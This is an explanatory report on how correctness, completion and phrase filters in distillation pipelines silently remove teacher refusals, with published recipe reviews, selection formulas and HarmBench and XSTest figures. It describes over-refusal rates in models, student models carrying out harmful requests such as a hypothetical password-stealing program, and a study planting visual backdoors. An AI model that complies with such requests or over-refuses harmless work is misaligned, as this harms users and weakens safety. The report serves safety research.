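# How correctness and completion filters remove teacher refusals from distillation data

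## How teacher answers are filtered and where refusals drop out

Distillation trains one language model on the output of another. A strong model, the teacher, writes answers to a large set of prompts, and a smaller or cheaper model, the student, learns to imitate them. Small models often learn step-by-step reasoning this way because it takes far less computing power than the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher. In some versions, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every next word, but this report covers the version that uses only the teacher's text.

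Developers usually filter a teacher model's answers before training a student on them, mostly to remove wrong answers and unfinished tasks. The filter can also remove refusals of dangerous requests and statements of not knowing, because neither gives a correct answer or completes a task. The training data can therefore lose examples of cautious behaviour without anyone having decided to remove them. Distilled students are often less safe than their teachers, and this filtering is an obvious possible cause. How plausible a cause it is depends partly on the details of the pipeline.

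### Two prompts in one pipeline

Suppose a builder starts with two prompts. The first is a school problem that *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) quotes from its training data. It asks what fraction of a wall Heidi can paint in 9 minutes if the whole wall takes her 45. The second, invented for this example, asks for a program that copies the saved passwords out of a stranger's browser, and it comes with automatic tests that a working program would pass.

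The builder uses rejection sampling, which means sending each prompt to the teacher eight times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and keeping only the answers that pass a check. For Heidi's wall, the builder has a reference answer of 1/5. A short script extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the reference, which is easy if the model puts its answer in a fixed place such as a box, as in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If seven responses end in 1/5 and one ends in 1/4, the builder keeps the seven that match.

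In the password example, suppose the teacher refuses six times and writes the program twice. The script looks for code to run, finds none in the six refusals, and marks them as failures. The two programs pass their tests and move on to the next step.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The builder adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the stored response, including the trace, meaning the reasoning that comes before the final answer. In symbols, training minimises

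$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* a stored response, *π* the student's probability for the next token and *D* the dataset that survived the check. Rejected answers do not appear in the formula. The six refusals therefore do not push the student away from refusing; they simply have no effect on it. What does have an effect is the pair of worked examples of password theft. (Preference training is harsher. Tiwari and colleagues also test a method that raises correct answers relative to incorrect ones, and there a refusal with the label "incorrect" would count directly against refusing.)

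Fine-tuning can teach refusal just as well as it teaches compliance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), summarising earlier work, gives the rule of thumb that pairing a toxic prompt with a refusal in about 5% of training examples is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. If so, a filter can make a difference by deleting relatively few examples, and a builder who notices the loss can repair it by adding relatively few refusals.

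### Filters that aim at refusals and filters that hit them by accident

A correctness filter keeps an answer only if it matches a reference, passes tests or satisfies a judge, usually another language model with grading instructions. Builders choose among these checks based on what they can compare the answer with. *MatVerse* (2026), which presents a model for materials science, used different procedures depending on whether a reliable reference answer existed. For newly generated problems without one, it had the teacher write ten independent solutions and judged quality by how well they agreed.

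A completion filter keeps an answer or a run only if it is finished or achieves the task. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. In software engineering, the usual test is whether the agent's final patch to the code passes a set of tests. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of roughly 25,000 runs in SWE-smith, a public dataset, failed, and that standard practice discards all the failed runs. Other completion filters are less strict. For *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), researchers ran GPT-5.5 as a teacher on logged customer-support conversations and excluded every episode without a closing action, including any in which the agent just stopped. A request for clarification counts as a closing action, so an agent that stops to ask the customer something can pass.

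A refusal filter removes refusals on purpose, often by searching for stock phrases. To get cleaner data, *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023) deleted samples that contained strings like "As an AI". This removed 1–2% of the data, while a relevance check in the same pipeline removed 40–50%. Refusals can also be filtered out for experimental control. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), which studies hidden triggers in models that handle images, removed all refusals so that the training methods it compared had equal amounts of relevant data.

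Only the refusal filter is meant to remove refusals. Correctness and completion filters remove them as a side effect, because their rules don't distinguish a justified refusal from a mistake such as an arithmetic slip. These accidental removals are also harder to spot afterwards. A builder who deletes refusals on purpose can report how many there were, as the 2023 team did, whereas a correctness filter normally produces a single count of rejected answers that doesn't list refusals separately.

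### Refusals, abstentions and caveats

Filters do not treat all cautious answers alike. In a refusal, the model declines a request because the request is harmful or not permitted. In an abstention, the model declines because it does not know the answer or the question has none. A caveat is a warning or qualification in a response that otherwise does what the user asked.

Papers define refusal and abstention differently. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, separate the two much as above. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, call both refusals, divide them into "cannot" and "should not", and include responses that decline only part of a request. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Know Your Limits*, put all of these under abstention, even a cautious answer with a disclaimer.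 The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count a response as an abstention if it points out a flaw in the question, but not if it answers the question as written without enough caveats. A count of "refusals" in one paper may therefore include or exclude what another calls abstentions.

With the narrow definitions, the typical outcomes are these:

| Teacher's response | Correctness filter on the final answer | Completion filter | Refusal filter with a phrase list |
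|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Drops it: nothing matches the reference | Drops it: the task is not done | Drops it, as intended |
| Abstention | Drops it, unless the reference says "unanswerable" | Drops it, unless the rules count it as a valid ending | Drops it if the wording is on the list |
| Right answer with a caveat | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops the whole response if the wording is on the list |

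The caveat survives because the check and the training use different parts of the response. In Tiwari and colleagues' work, the coding check extracts and runs the Python block, but the student trains on the full text. They report that one response of 6,945 tokens passed with a correct function followed by unrelated code for Android permissions. An answer to the Heidi problem also passed, although it went on to discuss spelling after reaching 1/5. A sentence advising the reader to ask a pharmacist will pass for the same reason. A judge that grades the entire response could reject the caveat, depending on its instructions.

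Filters remove abstentions more often than caveats. If the teacher says "I don't know" to a hard question seven times out of eight and guesses correctly once, the filter removes all seven honest answers and keeps only the confident guess.

Phrase lists make even cruder distinctions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) searched model outputs for strings that included "i cannot", "i do not have" and "it is not appropriate", which mix inability with disapproval. The researchers used the list to score evaluations, not to build training data, but they ran into the same problem. They could not tell from the wording alone whether declining was the right response, so they had to decide task by task. They counted refusals as correct on a disinformation task and dropped them on their other tasks, which covered medical exam questions and trivia.

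### How a refusal comes to be missing

A finished dataset with no refusals in it can have come about in three ways.

The filter may have rejected the refusal and kept another answer to the same prompt, as happened with the password request above. This is the worst case for safety because the prompt stays in the data with only harmful answers.

If the teacher had refused all eight times, no response would have passed the tests and the prompt itself would have been dropped. Losses of this kind are common in ordinary maths data. Tiwari and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 12,000 problems and kept the 57,380 correct ones, which covered 8,739 problems. The other 3,261 problems, more than a quarter, were dropped. By subtraction, about 12,500 of the 38,620 rejected answers belonged to problems that kept at least one correct answer, and about 26,100 belonged to the dropped problems. The filter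 was removing wrong answers from a fairly small teacher, so these proportions don't show how often refusals are lost. Refusals would be lost in the same two ways, though, and a teacher that refuses consistently would lose whole prompts more often than single answers.

The remaining possibility is that the teacher was never sent harmful requests. Most such requests have no reference answer and no tests, so a builder who collects only prompts with checkable answers will never ask the teacher for a phishing email. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, provide an unusually clear example. They took their questions only from maths, code and science. They tested many ways of filtering answers, found no worthwhile gain, and built their final set of 1.2 million examples without an answer filter. If that dataset contains no refusals of phishing requests, a correctness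 filter cannot be the reason.

Turning the filter off shows which refusals it removed. If another answer had taken the refusal's place, the six refusals reappear beside the two programs. If the whole prompt had been dropped, it returns with its eight refusals. If the prompt was never sent to the teacher, nothing changes. The filter therefore causes only the first two kinds of loss. The third comes from how the builder chose the questions, so a better filter would not help.

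Anyone who has only the published dataset cannot tell a prompt that was removed from one that was never asked. That requires the original prompt list or the log of rejected answers. For the same reason, the absence of refusals from an unsafe student's training data does not show that filtering made the student unsafe.

### Measuring what the student does

Two rates describe the result. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines.

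*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a standard tool for measuring harmful compliance. It consists of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, in areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. A classifier decides whether the model's output carries out the behaviour, and the score is the share of test prompts on which it does. Its purpose is to compare automated attacks, which are programs that search for wordings that get past a model's refusals. Testers can also send the behaviours as plain requests to measure harmful compliance in ordinary use, which will generally differ from the rate under attack.

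The classifier must count a response as harmful if it opens with a refusal but then does the harmful thing, and it must not count a harmless paragraph that achieves nothing. A weak distilled student can therefore get a good score through incompetence, without refusing. Mazeika and colleagues also found that output length could shift the results of older, phrase-matching measures by up to 30%, and they fixed the limit at 512 tokens, which is short for a student that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

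*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, "kill a Python process" is paired with "kill a person". The researchers sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where a response both declines and helps. For some nonsensical questions, they also accepted responses that said the question had no sensible answer, so that justified abstentions didn't count as over-refusal.

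Their results on 2023 models show why refusal rates are needed for both safe and harmful prompts. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and at least partly refused 24 of the 25 that had an explicitly safe setting, such as a video game. Mistral's 7B model fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe prompts. If a student refuses fewer safe prompts than its teacher, it may only have stopped refusing harmless requests, so harmful requests are needed to test whether it has stopped refusing those too.

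## What published data recipes keep and discard

Model developers often publish technical reports on how they made their training data, and these reports are the main public evidence of which filters they use. Developers commonly check answers for correctness. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists "verified SFT [supervised fine-tuning] and distillation" as one of four groups of techniques behind open reasoning models. It is harder to find out what happens to refusals.

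### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

The best-known recipe is in the supplement to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, assembled about 800,000 examples partway through training its R1 reasoning model. It later fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples, and many later projects use these distilled R1 students for comparison.

For the reasoning data, an unfinished version of R1 wrote several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. For some prompts, DeepSeek gave its DeepSeek-V3 model the reference answer and the generated answer and asked it to judge whether the generated one was correct. The published example of this grading prompt allows only "correct" and "incorrect". An answer is incorrect if it has major errors or "completely deviates from the core of the question", which would probably include a refusal. DeepSeek also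 discarded traces that were hard to read, such as ones that mixed languages.

The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. The full dataset breaks down as follows (the shares are calculated from the published counts):

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens per example |
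|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 |
| STEM | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 |

The table has no separate row for safety. Any refusals of harmful requests are presumably in the general row, which DeepSeek describes as creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play. General examples are short, so they make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens. Because the training loss adds up over tokens, they have less weight in training than their share of examples suggests.

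DeepSeek does not report how many answers it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how many were refusals. There were probably few, because maths and code problems rarely give a model anything to refuse and the teacher had not yet been through the main safety stage. That stage was the second round of reinforcement learning, which took place after the 800,000 examples were complete. Only in that round did DeepSeek use its safety reward model, which was trained on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses to score answers as safe or unsafe. R1 went through this round, but the distilled Qwen and Llama models were only fine-tuned. If those students refuse too little, the choice of prompts and the timing of the safety training are at least as plausible a cause as the correctness filter.

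DeepSeek doesn't explain why it kept only correct answers. *ReThinker* (2026), which describes a system for scientific reasoning with tools, says it discarded runs with wrong final answers so that the student would not inherit faulty reasoning or made-up solutions. That reason doesn't apply to a refusal, which contains neither. *ReThinker* also discarded runs with too few tool calls to resolve the question, which would remove immediate refusals because they contain no tool calls.

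### Recipes that delete refusals by phrase

In 2023 and 2024, some builders of distillation data deleted refusals on purpose. Their student models are long out of date, but the recipes are still useful because they describe the deletion openly.

*Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* reports removing 1–2% of its data as "illegal or unhelpful text", a rate that few papers publish. If that percentage applies to the full set of 107,000 examples, the researchers removed roughly 1,000 to 2,000. ChatGPT had written the questions and answers from school and university syllabuses in 45 subjects, so few of the deleted refusals can have concerned dangerous requests.

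*GEITje 7B Ultra* (Vanroy, 2024) used a much broader list to filter training data for a Dutch chat model. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and Vanroy dropped every sample that contained an apology such as "sorry" or "spijt me" (roughly "I'm sorry"), the words "AI-model" or "AI-assistent", or any mention of a knowledge cut-off. The "AI-model" rule was meant to avoid answers like "As an AI model, ...", but Vanroy gives no separate reason for the apology rule. That rule would remove most polite refusals, along with any letter of apology a user had requested. Most of the data consists of conversations with several turns, and a single "sorry" removes the whole conversation. The cut-off rule is more likely to remove abstentions, because a model that can't answer a question about recent events will often mention when its training data ends.

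Vanroy doesn't count the refusals removed, but in one dataset they can't exceed about 14% of the conversations, since the English original had 10,000 and the filtered Dutch version has 8,614. Some of those losses may have had nothing to do with the phrase list. Vanroy generated the data through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter may have blocked some prompts, for instance on self-harm. A blocked prompt never gets an answer, so there is no refusal to keep.

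*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) removed every example containing a refusal phrase from Tulu2Mix, a general training set of roughly 300,000 examples, before adding its own safety data. It did so because some of Tulu2Mix's answers to harmful requests began with a refusal and then complied anyway, and a student can't learn to refuse consistently from such answers. The filter also removed sound refusals, and the paper doesn't report how many examples were lost. The added safety data consisted of 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, the paper's own dataset. Half of these pair harmful requests with refusals, and the other half pair harmless requests with helpful answers.

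They also trained Llama 2 7B on the original mix and on the stripped mix with nothing added, so their results isolate the effect of the phrase filter:

| Training data | Harmful requests carried out (HarmBench) | Unsafe prompts refused (XSTest) | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | Win rate on general instructions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 20.8% | 83.0% | 9.6% | 72.7% |
| Refusals removed | 59.1% | 79.5% | 8.4% | 75.9% |
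| Refusals removed, WildJailbreak added | 3.1% | 86.5% | 8.8% | 74.6% |

On HarmBench, which here used plain requests without attacks, removing the refusals nearly tripled harmful compliance. The effect was much smaller on XSTest, where the student's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell by 3.5 points, or about seven prompts out of 200. The filter's apparent damage therefore depends heavily on the test. Even when trained without refusals, the student still refused four out of five of the unsafe XSTest prompts. It may have learned this from refusals that the phrase list missed, or from the text Meta originally used to train Llama 2.

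The stripped mix also gave a slightly higher win rate on general instructions. A builder who looked only at that score would conclude that the filter had improved the data.

This is good evidence that deleting refusals can make a student less safe, but it doesn't show that correctness filters have the same effect. The phrase list filtered a general dataset that included harmful requests and refusals of them. A correctness filter is usually applied to maths and code data, which contains far fewer refusals.

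In a smaller series of runs, the same team measured how much safety data it takes to repair the loss. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 from the stripped mix made a clear difference, but getting satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time took up to 60,000. That is far above the rule of thumb that refusals in 5% of the data are often enough, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests and the tests included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

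Researchers still remove refusals for experimental control. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, the experimenters planted refusals in the teacher, and deleting them sharply weakened the behaviour in students that learned from answers the teacher had written in advance.

### Recent open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data as well as its models, so its recipes are unusually easy to inspect. It fine-tuned *Tulu 3* (2024) on 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (12%) were about safety and "noncompliance". Noncompliance prompts are requests that a model should not simply go along with for reasons other than safety, such as being out of scope. The team added both kinds so that the model would reliably reject unsafe requests and handle less clear-cut ones sensibly.

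The only content filter they describe for the whole collection removes empty messages and those containing certain keywords, such as "OpenAI". It would delete a refusal that began "As an AI developed by OpenAI", though it isn't aimed at refusals. The team says only that the filter makes the final counts slightly lower than the published ones.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later and larger dataset from the same laboratory, with about 2.27 million examples for a reasoning model. Its builders treated each kind of prompt differently:

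- **Code:** For one large part of the code data, an open model called QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers per prompt. The team kept the ones that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.
- **Maths:** For the largest source, the team reused existing traces and had QwQ-32B redo the unfinished ones. They discarded any that were still unfinished.
- **Precise instructions:** A program checked whether each answer met the stated constraints, such as a word limit, and the team kept only those that did.
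- **Safety:** The team reused safety prompts from Tülu 3 and had DeepSeek-R1 write new answers. This produced 89,642 examples, about 4% of the total.

The correctness checks apply to the first three groups, where a justified refusal would be rare. The safety answers skip these checks, so a refusal can stay in the data without matching a reference answer. However, none of the filters the team lists checks whether R1 refused when it should have, so the quality of the safety examples depends on R1's own judgement.

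The team reports that each phase of filtering removed between 0 and 1% of the data from most sources. In a dataset this size, 1% is about 23,000 examples, equal in size to a quarter of all the safety data. Filtering could therefore remove a large share of the refusals even when the overall removal rate is low.

One of the Olmo 3 filters can remove refusals because it screens for unsafe content rather than correctness. Part of the chat data comes from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and the Olmo team removed prompts and responses labeled unsafe in that collection. This keeps harmful answers out of the training data, but it also removes harmful requests that the teacher might have refused. The curated safety prompts at least partly make up for this.

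*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar rule for a dataset of 871,000 examples. Its builders removed "harmful content" in the same step as endless repetition and personal information. They don't specify whether the rule looks at the request, the answer or both. If it looks at the request, it also removes good refusals of harmful requests.

The Olmo 3 team also used 113,777 code examples from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets. Their filters removed very few samples from the Nemotron data compared with similar datasets, which suggests that it contained few unfinished answers or mentions of other companies' models. The filters don't check for refusals, so this result doesn't show whether Nvidia had already removed them.

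Completion filters are less settled. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) only experimented with dropping unfinished agent runs and with keeping just the runs that passed their tests.

### How silent the loss is

The recipes with the most detail differ in what they disclose:

| Recipe | Filter that could remove refusals | What the builders report about the loss | Safety data for the student |
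|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Correctness | Only the number of examples kept | No separate category |
| *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* | Phrase list | 1–2% of samples | None described |
| Vanroy | Phrase list | Only the size of the filtered datasets | None among the listed sources |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | Phrase list | No count, but a test of the effect on the student | 200,000 examples, half of them refusals |
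| *Tulu 3* | Keywords such as "OpenAI" | "Slightly lower" totals | 110,983 prompts |
| *Olmo 3* | Correctness, completion, "unsafe" labels | 0–1% per phase for most sources | 89,642 examples |

Builders are open about their filters, and those who delete refusals on purpose say so and usually give a reason. But none of the correctness-filtered recipes here includes a count of the refusals removed by accident. There is no sign that anyone is hiding this loss.

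A better count would be easy to produce. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, provides part of it by listing the number of prompts from each data source and the number of samples left after filtering. Readers can use figures like these to see whether a source of safety prompts shrank more than a source of maths problems. To identify refusals, the builders would also have to record the type of each rejected answer.

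Recipes like Olmo 3's probably lose few refusals by accident, because their safety prompts never go through the correctness filter. It matters more whether the builder included safety prompts and how well the teacher answered them. The risk of accidental loss is greater when a builder applies the same check to every prompt, or takes harmful requests from general chat data and filters them by phrase or topic.

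Even a complete record of the fine-tuning data would not show how the student behaves. The student may already refuse some requests before distillation starts, and later training can change what it learned. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 87.2 after preference training, and 85.5 after a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

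Builders also don't always publish the most useful measurement, which is how safety data affects a model's safety. When the Olmo 3 team added safety data to a small base mix of 100,000 examples, the average score rose from 39.2 to 40.9, so the data did no overall harm to the model's abilities. But the nine benchmarks in that comparison cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code, chat and instruction following, and none measures safety.

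## What filtering does to the share of refusals

Dataset builders rarely publish how many refusals a filter removed, but simple arithmetic shows how many it can remove and which prompts this should affect most.

### The selection formula

In an invented example, a teacher generates 1,000 answers, of which 200 are refusals. The filter accepts 10% of the refusals and 80% of the other answers, which leaves 20 refusals and 640 other answers. The share of refusals falls from 20% to about 3%.

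In general, let *r* be the share of refusals before filtering, $a_R$ the acceptance rate for refusals and $a_N$ the acceptance rate for all other answers. Accepted refusals make up $r\,a_R$ of everything the teacher wrote, and other accepted answers make up $(1-r)\,a_N$. The share of refusals after filtering is therefore

$$r' = \frac{r\,a_R}{r\,a_R + (1-r)\,a_N}$$

The same result is simpler in odds, meaning the number of refusals for each other answer:

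$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{a_R}{a_N}$$

So the filter multiplies the odds of a refusal by $a_R/a_N$. In the example, the odds start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.1/0.8 gives about 0.031, which is 20 to 640.

The share of refusals depends on how often the filter discards refusals relative to other answers, however much it discards overall. A filter that discards 90% of each leaves the share unchanged. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rare words in a small language model that was retrained on its own output for ten generations. Keeping a random half of the output each time had the same effect as no filter, and 57% of the original rare-word coverage survived. Keeping the half that the model rated most likely left 5%.

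The formula is an application of Bayes' rule. Russo (2026) shows in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that when a model perfectly imitates its own accepted answers, the new probability of each answer is its old probability times its acceptance rate, divided by the average acceptance rate. Adding up the new probabilities of all refusals gives the formula above. Russo assumes that some answer can pass. If a teacher always refuses and refusals never pass, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and in practice the prompt drops out of the data.

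Russo also proves that, to a first approximation, this kind of training improves the pass rate the most for a given amount of change in the model. The measure of change heavily penalises making rare answers common but only lightly penalises dropping common ones, so nothing in the method protects refusals. If a model refuses 90% of the time and all its other answers pass, training on the accepted answers eliminates the refusals and raises the pass rate from 10% to 100%, a tenfold improvement by the filter's standard.

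Russo's guarantee that the pass rate cannot fall applies only to what the filter checks. When the check differs from the builder's real goal, the effect on that goal depends on the correlation between the two. On a harmful request where the builder wants a refusal but only compliance passes, the correlation is −1, so any increase in the pass rate makes results worse by the builder's real goal.

The ratio $a_R/a_N$ can also be above 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling that uses a reward model to score the quality of answers instead of comparing them with a reference answer. A reward model can score a good refusal above a harmful answer, as the safety reward model behind *DeepSeek-R1* can. If such a filter accepted 90% of refusals and 10% of harmful answers (invented rates), a refusal share of 50% would rise to 90%.

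When refusals are common, a strict filter that passes only a few of them can still leave a large share in the data. If a teacher refuses 90% of the time and a judge passes one refusal in 20 and every other answer, refusals make up 31% of what remains. Judges also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models label the same 35,005 responses to harmful prompts. Of the 30,453 that one judge labelled as refusals, the other labelled 1,580 as partial compliance and 940 as full compliance. Estimates of *r* and $a_R$ therefore depend on which judge labels the responses.

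### Maths prompts

Suppose a teacher refuses one maths problem in 1,000, perhaps because the problem mentions poison, and the filter rejects every refusal. This is the strongest possible selection against refusals, since it multiplies their odds by zero, but it only lowers their share from 0.1% to 0%. A filter can't lower the share by more than its starting value, *r*. The refusals removed here are also over-refusals, which the builder doesn't want the student to learn.

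*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure how far a filter shifts the distribution of answers. For a pass/fail check, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of the accepted answers from the original ones equals minus the natural logarithm of the acceptance rate. If a filter removes all refusals and nothing else, the divergence is 0.001 when refusals make up one in 1,000 answers and 2.3 when they make up 90%.

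A low overall share of refusals can be misleading if the dataset is mixed. For example, a dataset might contain 95,000 maths answers with no refusals and 5,000 answers to harmful requests, 4,500 of which are refusals. A filter that removes every refusal lowers the overall share from only 4.5% to zero, but it lowers the share on harmful requests from 90% to zero. It also removes nearly as many refusals as are often enough to teach refusal, which a rule of thumb puts at about 5% of the data. The formula is therefore most informative when applied to each kind of prompt separately.

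### Many draws from a cautious teacher

Suppose a teacher refuses a harmful prompt 90% of the time. The builder draws 16 answers and applies a filter that passes every compliant answer and rejects every refusal. The chance that all 16 are refusals is $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. In the other 81% of cases, at least one compliant answer passes, and the student trains only on compliant answers to a prompt that the teacher usually refuses.

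The filter leaves no refusals for any prompt that survives, however many answers are drawn. Drawing more answers raises a prompt's chance of surviving, from 34% with four draws to 99.9% with 64. If only half of the compliant answers are good enough to pass the check, the chance with 16 draws falls to 56%.

The 81% figure depends on the teacher having the same 90% refusal rate on every prompt. A teacher could also average 90% by always refusing nine prompts in ten and always answering the tenth. Then only one prompt in ten would survive, no matter how many answers the builder drew. Real teachers are probably somewhere in between. Statisticians describe this with the correlation between draws, which is 0 if all prompts have the same refusal rate and 1 if the teacher either always refuses or always answers a given prompt.

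*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) works out the probability that no draw succeeds when success rates vary between prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) writes the same result as a product. With "success" meaning a compliant answer, the chance that at least one of *n* draws complies is

$$1-\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

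The average compliance rate is α/(α+β), and the correlation is 1/(α+β+1). An average of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 correspond to α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, which gives these results:

| Draws per prompt | Prompts that survive if each has a 90% refusal rate | Prompts that survive if the average is 90% and the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 16 | 81% | 29% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 38% |

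*UpSkill* (2026) gives a quicker rule of thumb, which estimates the effective number of draws by dividing the actual number, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1) × the correlation. For 16 draws, the result is fewer than two effective draws and a predicted prompt survival rate of 18%, which is too low here.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured success on 99 coding problems and found median correlations across 14 systems of 0.74 with one prompt style and 0.77 with the other. Those figures are for correct code, but refusals show a similar pattern. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven open models refused when they always chose the most likely next token. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0, a common setting. The share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten answers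 ranged from 3% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 17% (Qwen2.5-7B).

Qwen2.5-7B refused about 94.5% of the time across these draws. If that rate had applied to every prompt, about 43% of prompts would have produced at least one non-refusal. A correlation slightly above 0.4 between draws for the same prompt would account for the measured 17%. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so the non-refusals weren't all dangerous. Raising the temperature to 2.0, which makes unlikely words more common, increased the range across the seven models to 15–38%.

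Larsen's results show that the prompts most exposed to filtering are those a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful prompts 20 times, at temperatures from 0 to 1. They gave the same kind of response all 20 times on 72–82% of prompts, mostly a refusal. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, or 13%, the model complied at least once. The median compliance rate in that group was about half, so these were largely prompts with mixed responses rather than prompts with a single compliant response in 20.

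Copyright requests were by far the least stable. In the category analysis, 89% of them produced mixed responses by Larsen's threshold, and the compliance rate was 46%. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable. A completion filter would raise the compliance rate for copyright requests from 46% to 100% in the filtered data and would remove all the self-harm prompts. The models in both experiments are smaller than most teachers, and a stronger teacher may be more consistent.

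Correlation between draws reduces the number of harmful prompts that survive, but not the number of harmful answers. Suppose a builder sends 100 harmful prompts to a teacher that refuses 90% of the time on average, and draws 16 answers to each. About 160 of the 1,600 answers will be compliant in either case. They will come from about 81 prompts if the draws are uncorrelated, and from about 29 if the correlation is 0.5.

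The share of harmful prompts in the data therefore depends on how many accepted answers the builder keeps per prompt. Suppose the builder adds 100 ordinary prompts that the teacher always answers correctly. If the builder keeps every accepted answer, the ordinary prompts supply 1,600 examples and the harmful ones 160, or 9% of the total. If the builder keeps one answer per prompt, the harmful prompts make up 45% of the data without correlation and 22% with it. Keeping one answer per prompt is a sensible way to stop easy problems from dominating a dataset, but it also gives more weight to requests the teacher usually refused.

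*SlimSearcher* (2026), a recipe for training web-research agents, goes further in this direction. It ran each query four times and dropped queries that always failed or always succeeded, to select tasks that were hard but solvable. It then trained on the most efficient successful run for each remaining query. If the pool included harmful requests, the same rule would remove those that the teacher refused in all four runs and those that it carried out in all four. It would keep the requests with mixed results, each with a single example of compliance. A request that the teacher refuses 90% of the time would have a 34% chance of being kept.

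### Repeated rounds

Some builders train a model on its own filtered answers, draw new answers from the result and filter again. If the ratio $a_R/a_N$ stays the same and each model reproduces its training data exactly, the filter multiplies the odds of a refusal by that ratio in every round. After *t* rounds,

$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0\times\left(\frac{a_R}{a_N}\right)^t$$

Repeated filtering can remove nearly all of a model's refusals even if no single round has a drastic effect. Suppose half of a model's answers to a set of prompts are refusals, and the filter accepts refusals half as often as other answers. The share of refusals falls from 50% to 33% after one round, then to 20%, 11%, 6% and 3% over the next four.

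Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, people choose one of several generated samples and are more likely to choose better ones, and the next model trains on the chosen samples. When there are many samples to choose from, each round multiplies a sample's probability by a weight that depends on its quality score. Over many rounds, the model converges on its highest-scoring outputs.

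Their analysis also shows that once all the outputs have the same score, further rounds change nothing. With a fixed pass/fail check, that happens after one round. Suppose the check always accepts refusals that offer an alternative and always rejects blunt ones, and the teacher writes equal numbers of each. The first round cuts the refusal share from 50% to 33%, but all the remaining refusals pass, so the share stays there. The fall to 3% requires a check that rejects refusals partly at random each time, as an inconsistent judge might.

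Ferbach and colleagues also consider adding some of the original data back in every round, which stops the decline. If half the data in each round comes from the original set, which is 50% refusals, the share of refusals cannot fall below 25%. With the same ratio of 0.5 as before, the share levels off at about 36%.

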